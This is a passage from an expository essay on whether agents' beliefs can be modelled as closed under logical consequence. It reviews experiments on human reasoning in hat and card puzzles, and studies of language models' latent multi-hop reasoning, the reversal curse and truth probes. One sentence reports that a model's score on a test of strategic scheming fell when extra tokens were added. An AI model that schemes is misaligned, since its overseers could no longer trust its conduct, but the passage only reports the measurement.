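Replacing the other players with computers removes doubt about them more thoroughly. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, did this with 249 people, mostly students in Adelaide. Each participant had a red or white hat on screen and played with three computers, whose hats she could see. The instructions told her that there was at least one red hat and that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. In every round, all four players answered "red", "white" or "I cannot possibly know".

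The reasoning is the same as in the dirty-faces game, with red hats in place of dirty faces, but the participant no longer has to wonder whether the other players are confused. She also has no reason to harm them, whereas Weber reported that some subjects sabotaged others out of spite.

The table shows how often people gave the answers that perfect reasoning requires. Bayer and Renou report all the figures, including those for Bayer and Chan's three-player games.

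| Other players | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, with Weber's payoffs | 87% | 11% | 5% | not tested |
| Two people, with a cost for waiting | 92% | 40% | 19% | not tested |
| Three perfect computers | 99% | 75% | 44% | 40% |

A logically omniscient participant would score 100 per cent throughout the bottom row. That prediction is almost always right for one step, wrong a quarter of the time for two, and wrong more than half the time for three.

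Bayer and Renou conclude that many of the failures in the earlier experiments may have come from doubts about the other players. They also warn that the comparison is difficult, partly because one player's mistake in the games between people could end the game before the others had shown what they could do. Bayer and Chan dropped the players whose games others had cut short, while Weber assumed that these players would have continued correctly, which probably overstated their ability.

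Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, tested the effect of doubt about other players' rationality more directly. The same 269 people in Leipzig played both with each other and with a perfect algorithm, in different orders so that practice wouldn't favour either. Grehl and Tutić found that beliefs about the other players' rationality were "completely irrelevant" to the limits on people's reasoning in this game. They also estimated people's reasoning ability to be lower than most earlier studies had.

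Grehl and Tutić compared the same people with both types of partner, so their result is better evidence about doubt than a comparison between separate experiments. It may not apply to Weber's version, where the payoffs gave players a good reason to be unsure what "up" meant. Either way, doubt can't explain the bottom row of the table, where participants answered three-step puzzles wrong more than half the time even though they knew their partners were perfect.

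### Misunderstanding, money and practice

Participants might also have misunderstood the computers. Bayer and Renou told them that the computers answered correctly, but not that the computers were programmed to treat participants' answers as correct too. To check whether this mattered, Bayer and Renou compared puzzles in which the participant's own hat was white with puzzles in which it was red.

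When a participant's hat is white, the computers with red hats announce their colour just before she has to name hers, which they could do only by relying on her earlier answers. When her hat is red, she gets no such sign that the computers are relying on her answers. If uncertainty about the computers had caused the mistakes, people should have done worse with red hats, but the 129 people who each played a single puzzle did not. Participants who answered all the control questions about the rules correctly solved 46 per cent of three-step puzzles, only slightly more than the 44 per cent solved by the whole group.

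Lack of incentive is harder to rule out, because Bayer and Renou did not compare high stakes with low ones. Ninety participants played two series of seven puzzles. They started with 35 Australian dollars and lost 2.50 for each puzzle they got wrong. A logically omniscient person would have kept all 35, but average payments in the four versions of the experiment ranged from 19.54 to 24.89. The Leipzig participants had less at stake. Someone who correctly named her type in the third round could expect about 45 euro cents, compared with 30 if she never named it. The lower stakes might be one reason they did worse.

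Participants in Adelaide were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to solve a puzzle the second time they saw it, even though the reward was the same. If they had failed the first time only because the reward was too small, they should have failed again. They improved even when nobody told them whether their answers were right, although a puzzle that ended as soon as they answered "I cannot possibly know" gave them a hint.

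At the start, many participants could have come to know the colour of their hat by reasoning, but they didn't know it when they had to answer. Duc's operator ⟨F⟩ marks this difference. A modeller shouldn't assume that someone who failed once will always fail.

Participants can also give correct answers without following the argument. "I cannot possibly know" is the right answer in every round until the last, and a confused participant is likely to say it too. In two-step puzzles, 91 per cent of first answers were right, but only 75 per cent of participants were still right after the second. Assuming logical omniscience is fairly safe for predicting only the first answer, but its success there isn't evidence that people have followed the argument.

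### Limited depth or an insight that people lack

The success rate in Adelaide fell by 31 percentage points from two-step to three-step puzzles, but by only 4 from three-step to four-step puzzles. Success on three-step puzzles was also more strongly correlated with success on four-step puzzles (0.64) than success on two-step puzzles was with either (0.42 and 0.43). Bayer and Renou infer that people who can solve a three-step puzzle have probably understood the general principle.

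This is awkward for models that give each agent a maximum depth of reasoning, as Jago's and Arthaud and Rinard's do. If a modeller saw someone solve a three-step puzzle and set that person's limit at three, the modeller would probably be wrong about the next puzzle, because a person who has found the general method may be able to go much further. Nobody in this experiment had to go beyond four steps, though.

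Other games offer no such short cut. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) cites several researchers who found that both children and adults have trouble reasoning in games about what one person knows about another's knowledge. Cedegao, Ham and Holliday studied this in *Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?* (2021), using a card game called Aces and Eights. The pack has four aces and four eights. Each of the three players gets two cards that only the other two can see, and the last two cards stay face down. The players take turns saying whether they know their own cards.

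Suppose a participant, Eva, has two aces. Amy has one ace and one eight, and Ben has two eights. Eva sees three eights and an ace, so she knows that she has either two aces or one card of each kind. Ben says he doesn't know his cards, Eva says the same, and then Amy says she knows hers. Eva can now work out her own cards:

1. Suppose Eva has one card of each kind. Amy then sees three eights and an ace, and can't tell whether she has two aces or one of each. Nothing that Ben or Eva has said would help her.
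2. Suppose Eva has two aces. If Amy had two aces as well, Ben would have seen all four and known that he had eights. If Amy had two eights, Eva would have seen all four and known that she had aces. Neither of them knew, so Amy can tell that she has one of each.
3. Amy does know her cards, so Eva must have two aces.

Eva has to consider what Amy learned by reasoning about what Ben would have known. If Eva considers only which cards Amy can see, she can't make sense of Amy's announcement and has to guess.

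Cedegao and colleagues recruited 306 people online to play ten games each with two computers that always answered correctly. They first explained the answers to three practice games, and they paid 50 cents for every game won. A model of perfect reasoners predicts that everyone wins all ten games, but people did not. The analysis covers 211 participants. Of the other 95, 92 were excluded because they failed attention checks, gave answers that the rules made impossible, or took too long. The remaining participants were probably more careful than people in general, so their results should have been closer to the model's prediction than most people's would be.

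One alternative Cedegao and colleagues tried kept perfect reasoning but added a fixed chance of guessing at each answer. Another limited how many levels of "she knows that he knows" a player can consider, from zero to four, and let her sometimes fail to rule out a possibility that an announcement excludes. They found the second model's changes crucial for explaining why results varied between people and between games. That makes sense, because a fixed chance of guessing would affect easy and hard games equally.

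However, a model with limited reasoning doesn't always fit better than one with errors. Lin reanalysed Bayer and Chan's data with a model in which each player thinks the others reason less deeply than she does. A player at the lowest thinking level expects the others to choose at random, so she learns nothing from their choices. Players at higher levels do learn from the others' choices, and the higher their level, the sooner they realise their own faces are dirty. When both players in a pair are dirty, the ideal model predicts that both say so in the second round, while Lin's model spreads their claims over several rounds.

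Lin's model fitted about as well as a rival in which players have correct beliefs about how others play but don't always choose the best action. The data from the game therefore don't show whether people failed to draw the conclusion or drew it but chose a worse action anyway. Either model may do for predicting their choices, but finding out what they believe requires another kind of evidence.

### Mistakes about what other people know

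Anyone who assumes that an agent is logically omniscient is ascribing beliefs, and people do this to each other all the time. Bio and Khemlani tested how well they do it, using problems like this one:

- Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked.
- Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear".
- There is a globe in the library.

The premises imply that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows this, because nothing suggests that Taylor knows about the globe. Participants often said that Taylor did know, which Bio and Khemlani call an omniscience error. Assuming logical omniscience wouldn't justify their answer, since even a perfect reasoner would need both premises to infer the password.

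In most of the experiments, participants built their answers from sentence fragments on a screen. Some versions included problems where the agent was in the unlocked library and could probably see the globe. Bio and Khemlani counted "he knows the password" as an error in those problems too, which seems harsh, so the table gives a separate figure for locked rooms.

| Version | Participants | Errors, all problems | Errors, locked rooms only |
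|---|---|---|---|
| Basic problem | 54 | 44% | 33% |
| Different verbs in the problem and the answer | 43 | 50% | 46% |
| "You discover that" there is a globe | 43 | 39% | 34% |
| The problem says that the agent doesn't know about the globe | 45 | 27% | 27% |
| The same, asking what "you" or the agent can conclude | 55 | 17% | 17% |

The second version tested whether people were just copying "knows" from the problem, and the third made it clearer that the information was for the participant rather than the agent. Neither came close to removing the errors. When a further 55 people typed their answers freely, they still sometimes gave Taylor knowledge that only they had, but the error rate fell to 13 per cent, so the fragments probably prompted many of the errors in the other versions.

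Bio and Khemlani explain this by proposing that people picture a situation and mentally tag it with the name of whoever knows about it. Keeping one picture for Taylor and another for the facts strains working memory, so people sometimes put everything into Taylor's picture. A modeller who makes this mistake can't correct it by choosing a weaker logic, because her initial list of beliefs is already wrong.

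When the agent did know both premises, people usually assumed that the agent also knew what followed from them in one step. Participants were told that Sammy knows both that it's July and that if it's July then the animal is a fox. In 77 per cent of answers, they said that Sammy knows it's a fox. This assumption is usually safe, because nearly all adults accept modus ponens.

### Operators and their displays

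Engineers who design controls for cars, aircraft and medical machines have to predict what people will infer. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) starts from the interpreted-systems definition of knowledge, under which an operator knows whatever is true in every state where her displays and other information would be the same as they are now.

This definition is good at showing what a driver can't learn from a display. Suppose a car has a warning light that comes on when the brake fluid falls below a critical level. While the light is off, the driver can't know whether the fluid is leaking, however well she reasons. If the light may be broken, she also can't know that there is enough fluid. A designer who finds such a gap has to change the display, because training the driver to reason better won't help.

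The definition is much less reliable about what the operator does know, because it assumes she knows every consequence of what she sees. Moses and Shamo separate what the displays show her directly from the inferences she has learned to make. For example, a driver who has just passed a 25 mph sign and sees 40 on her speedometer can infer that she may get a ticket, because she has learned that speeding can lead to one. They argue that a realistic model must also limit how many inferences an operator can make at once, especially when time is short or safety is at stake.

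The paper proposes two tests for a design. Everything the operator knows according to the model must be true, and she must always be able to tell when the system is behaving abnormally. The case study is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

Assuming logical omniscience can make a dangerous design pass the second test. Suppose a control panel shows the temperature and the amount of gas in a sealed tank, and the operator must not open the tank if the pressure is too high. The two readings determine the pressure, so under the standard definition she knows whether the pressure is too high as soon as she sees them. In fact she has to remember the formula, work out the pressure and compare it with the limit. If she has two seconds to decide, she may open the tank even though the pressure is too high.

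The designer can't use the hat puzzles to decide how many inferences to allow, because the steps in them were about other players' reasoning, not about gas. She could time trained operators on the real panel or display the pressure next to its limit. With that display, the operator would only have to compare two numbers, which Moses and Shamo assume any competent operator does automatically.

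## Testing the assumption on language models

Anyone with a copy of a language model can read every number it computes, whereas nobody can look inside an operator's head to check whether she has worked out the pressure. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are called activations, and the model predicts the next token from the last one. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text.

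Grounded ascription would need a fixed translation from activations to beliefs, and researchers haven't agreed on one. They use three other standards:

- **A probe** is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers run true and false sentences through the model, record the activations and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If it then classifies a new sentence as true, they say that the model believes the sentence.
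- **The immediate answer** is the model's reply when it can't write anything first. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* enforced this with special prompts and restrictions on the form of the output.
- **The answer after written reasoning** comes once the model has written out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought.

### Two facts about Russ and Hay

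The standards can conflict over a very simple consequence. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could not have been trained on these facts before, so they could answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" only by combining them.

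There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training also included the combined question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the combined questions served as the test.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered the combined questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. In the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure answer probabilities, the right city was no more probable than a city taken at random from the other answers.

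| Standard | "Hay was born in Showing" | "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Believes it (assumed) | Doesn't believe it (assumed) |
| Immediate answer | Believes it | Doesn't believe it |
| Answer after written reasoning | Believes it | Usually believes it |

The experiment didn't include a truth probe, so the first row is an assumption. It is plausible because a probe reads activations from a single pass through the layers, and if the model doesn't combine the facts in that pass, there is nothing for the probe to detect. But the probe's sentence mentions Showing, and a model might recognise a city that it can't produce.

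If we assume that a language model's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, we will ascribe to it the belief about Russ's spouse. This is mostly harmless for predicting answers the model gives after written reasoning, but useless for predicting answers it gives immediately.

One possible cause is the order of the layers. The model has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so the first fact has to be available in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues forced this order by training the two kinds of fact into different layers, but the immediate answers stayed close to chance. The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could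 often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

### Facts learned in one direction

Language models had already had trouble with an even shorter inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model saw each fact in 30 wordings. For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly.

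| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

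GPT-4 easily made the same inference when the original sentence was in its prompt. It could therefore apply the rule, but not to facts it had learned in training. This complicates the advice to close an agent's beliefs under its real internal logic, because the inferences a language model can make depend on whether the premises are in its prompt or were learned in training.

A fair test also needs a reversed sentence that follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names may not produce one. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp, and it is right to reject "glon are more dangerous than femp".

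The failure also occurs in models newer than GPT-3. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models with standard training, including Gemma-3 4B, scored near 0 per cent on reversed questions. They then tried training in which the model sees a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. If the blank covers the first name, the model has to predict that name after seeing the second. This training raised Gemma's score to 45.0 per cent on invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words. When the blanks never covered the first name, both scores fell to 0.

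Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's activations for a fact with those for its reverse, to see whether the model now stored one fact that it could use in either direction. The activations were far apart. Given the difference between two activations, a simple classifier also couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stored the two separately, although these tests could have missed a more complicated link between them. A modeller who sees the correct reversed answers might conclude that the model's beliefs are closed under reversal. She would then expect it to reverse facts from ordinary training too, which it probably wouldn't do.

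Other designs may do better. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report one that reverses facts without reversed training data or blanks of this kind.

### Immediate answers from newer models

The strongest models now combine familiar facts much more easily. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5 per cent.

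| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but other replies may have involved hidden reasoning.

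Later in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani) compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each prompt. One group of questions starts from a city and asks for the inventor its airport is named after, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions in this group differ only in how they describe the city.

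| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

A modeller who assumes closure would predict the same score in every row for a model that knows the facts. Subramani doesn't report testing each fact separately, so some of the failures might come from missing facts. But missing facts probably don't explain the drop from 62 to 20 per cent, because the only extra fact is that Einstein was born in Ulm, which Astra almost certainly knows. Although there were few attempts, the drop is large.

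Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The limit depends heavily on the task. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but solved only 31 per cent of sudoku problems and 15 per cent of KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids. The puzzle solutions follow from the grid and the rules, so closure predicts a perfect score on all of these tasks.

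Even the number of steps a question requires is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text. Models correctly combined two facts in 80 per cent of cases when the link between them was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year.

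With general training, the ability to combine facts seems to develop late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can find someone's year of birth by way of another person. The models answered nearly every one-step question correctly, but only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 per cent on two-step questions. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage over guessing.

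In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned every fact separately and saw some of them in two-step combinations. They could then answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in a combination during training. Otherwise, their answers stayed near chance, even though they knew both facts.

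When the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the item that links the two facts, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they were never trained to do. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the upper and lower halves of the model share weights and running the activations through them twice, so that the layers that had learned to look up a fact could do it again for the second step.

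This fits the case of Russ and Hay, where the training never used Hay's birthplace in a longer inference. The creator of Python had probably come up in many combinations before anyone mentioned Kevin. Gemini and Astra's newer scores are also for facts from original training, so they don't show that those models could combine two invented facts learned separately.

### Written reasoning as reasoning time

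Steps of written reasoning play roughly the same role for a language model as ticks did for the delivery program. The program had to store *b* before it could derive *c*, and a model can write "Russ is married to Hay" before it looks up where Hay was born. A modeller could therefore count written steps and predict the answer about Showing only after the step that names Hay.

But a language model can compute more without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question, which gave Gemini 3 Pro more tokens to process but no information about the problem. Its score rose from 46 to 60 per cent on questions involving two facts and from 18 to 34 per cent on those involving three. Extra tokens can also lower scores. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, but counting to 10 lowered its score on a test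 of strategic scheming by 14. A theory of belief in which conclusions only accumulate over time would not predict that drop.

A language model may also form a belief before expressing it in text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that activations can indicate whether a later answer will be correct before the model writes the relevant reasoning. A modeller who waits for the written step may ascribe the belief too late.

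When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. A model can't add a layer when a problem needs another step, the way a student can think for another minute. Some designs send activations through the same layers more than once, and Subramani suspects that this accounts for much of Astra's improvement.

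The biggest difference is that the student may still know a theorem a week after working it out, while a standard language model starts each conversation in the same state. If the model works out today where Russ's spouse was born, its immediate answer tomorrow will be no better unless someone puts the conclusion in the prompt or trains the model on it. Assuming closure can be safe for an agent whose deductions finish soon enough, but a model like this has to redo its deductions in every conversation.

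### What a probe has to show

If a probe could read a model's beliefs reliably, a modeller wouldn't have to infer them from the model's answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The probe should mostly be right about subjects on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
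- **Coherence.** Its verdicts should be roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to compound sentences. If it finds belief in "Paris is in France", it should find disbelief in "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading activations should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use the representation to decide what to write. Suppose it recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

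A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. One set of probes scored over 80 per cent on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negations. The probes had evidently learned a property that coincides with truth only in affirmative sentences. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

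If a representation had to be perfectly coherent to count as belief, a model that missed any consequence would have no beliefs to test, and closure under logical consequence would be true by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by asking only for enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful, as it is for people.

### When coherence is built into the probe

A more practical circularity arises when researchers use coherence to train a probe. One method rewards a probe for giving a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. If the finished probe respects negation, that shows the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model's beliefs respect negation. The same problem arises if researchers train twenty probes without this reward and keep the one whose outputs best fit the rules of entailment.

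Such a probe may not be measuring beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties are just as coherent, such as being true in some particular possible world. If the world of a detective novel is complete, the set of sentences true in it is closed under classical logic. A probe that tracked truth in that world would look logically omniscient, whatever the model believed about the actual world.

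Answers can be made coherent in the same way. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. It describes a remedy called BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and uses a separate program to flip those that clash. The corrected answers may be useful, but they are consistent partly because of that program. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses consistency across related questions to identify a model's beliefs. A modeller who studied only the answers that passed this check would miss many of the failures she was looking for. The share of answers that pass is still informative, and it rises as models get larger.

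To avoid the circularity, researchers have to exclude the logical relation they are testing from both the training and the choice of probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does this by training probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and testing them on the negations. Its results, on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, suggest that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. If so, the earlier drop in accuracy may be partly due to the models researchers were using.

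Respecting negation falls far short of closure, since a model could reject "Hay was not born in Showing" and have no belief about where Russ's spouse was born. A probe trained on single facts could test for that belief, as long as researchers hadn't used combined facts to train or select it. They would compare the probe's output for "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" with its outputs for the same sentence with other cities from the data. If the probe clearly favored Showing, that would be evidence that the model had combined the facts, even if the model's immediate answer was wrong.
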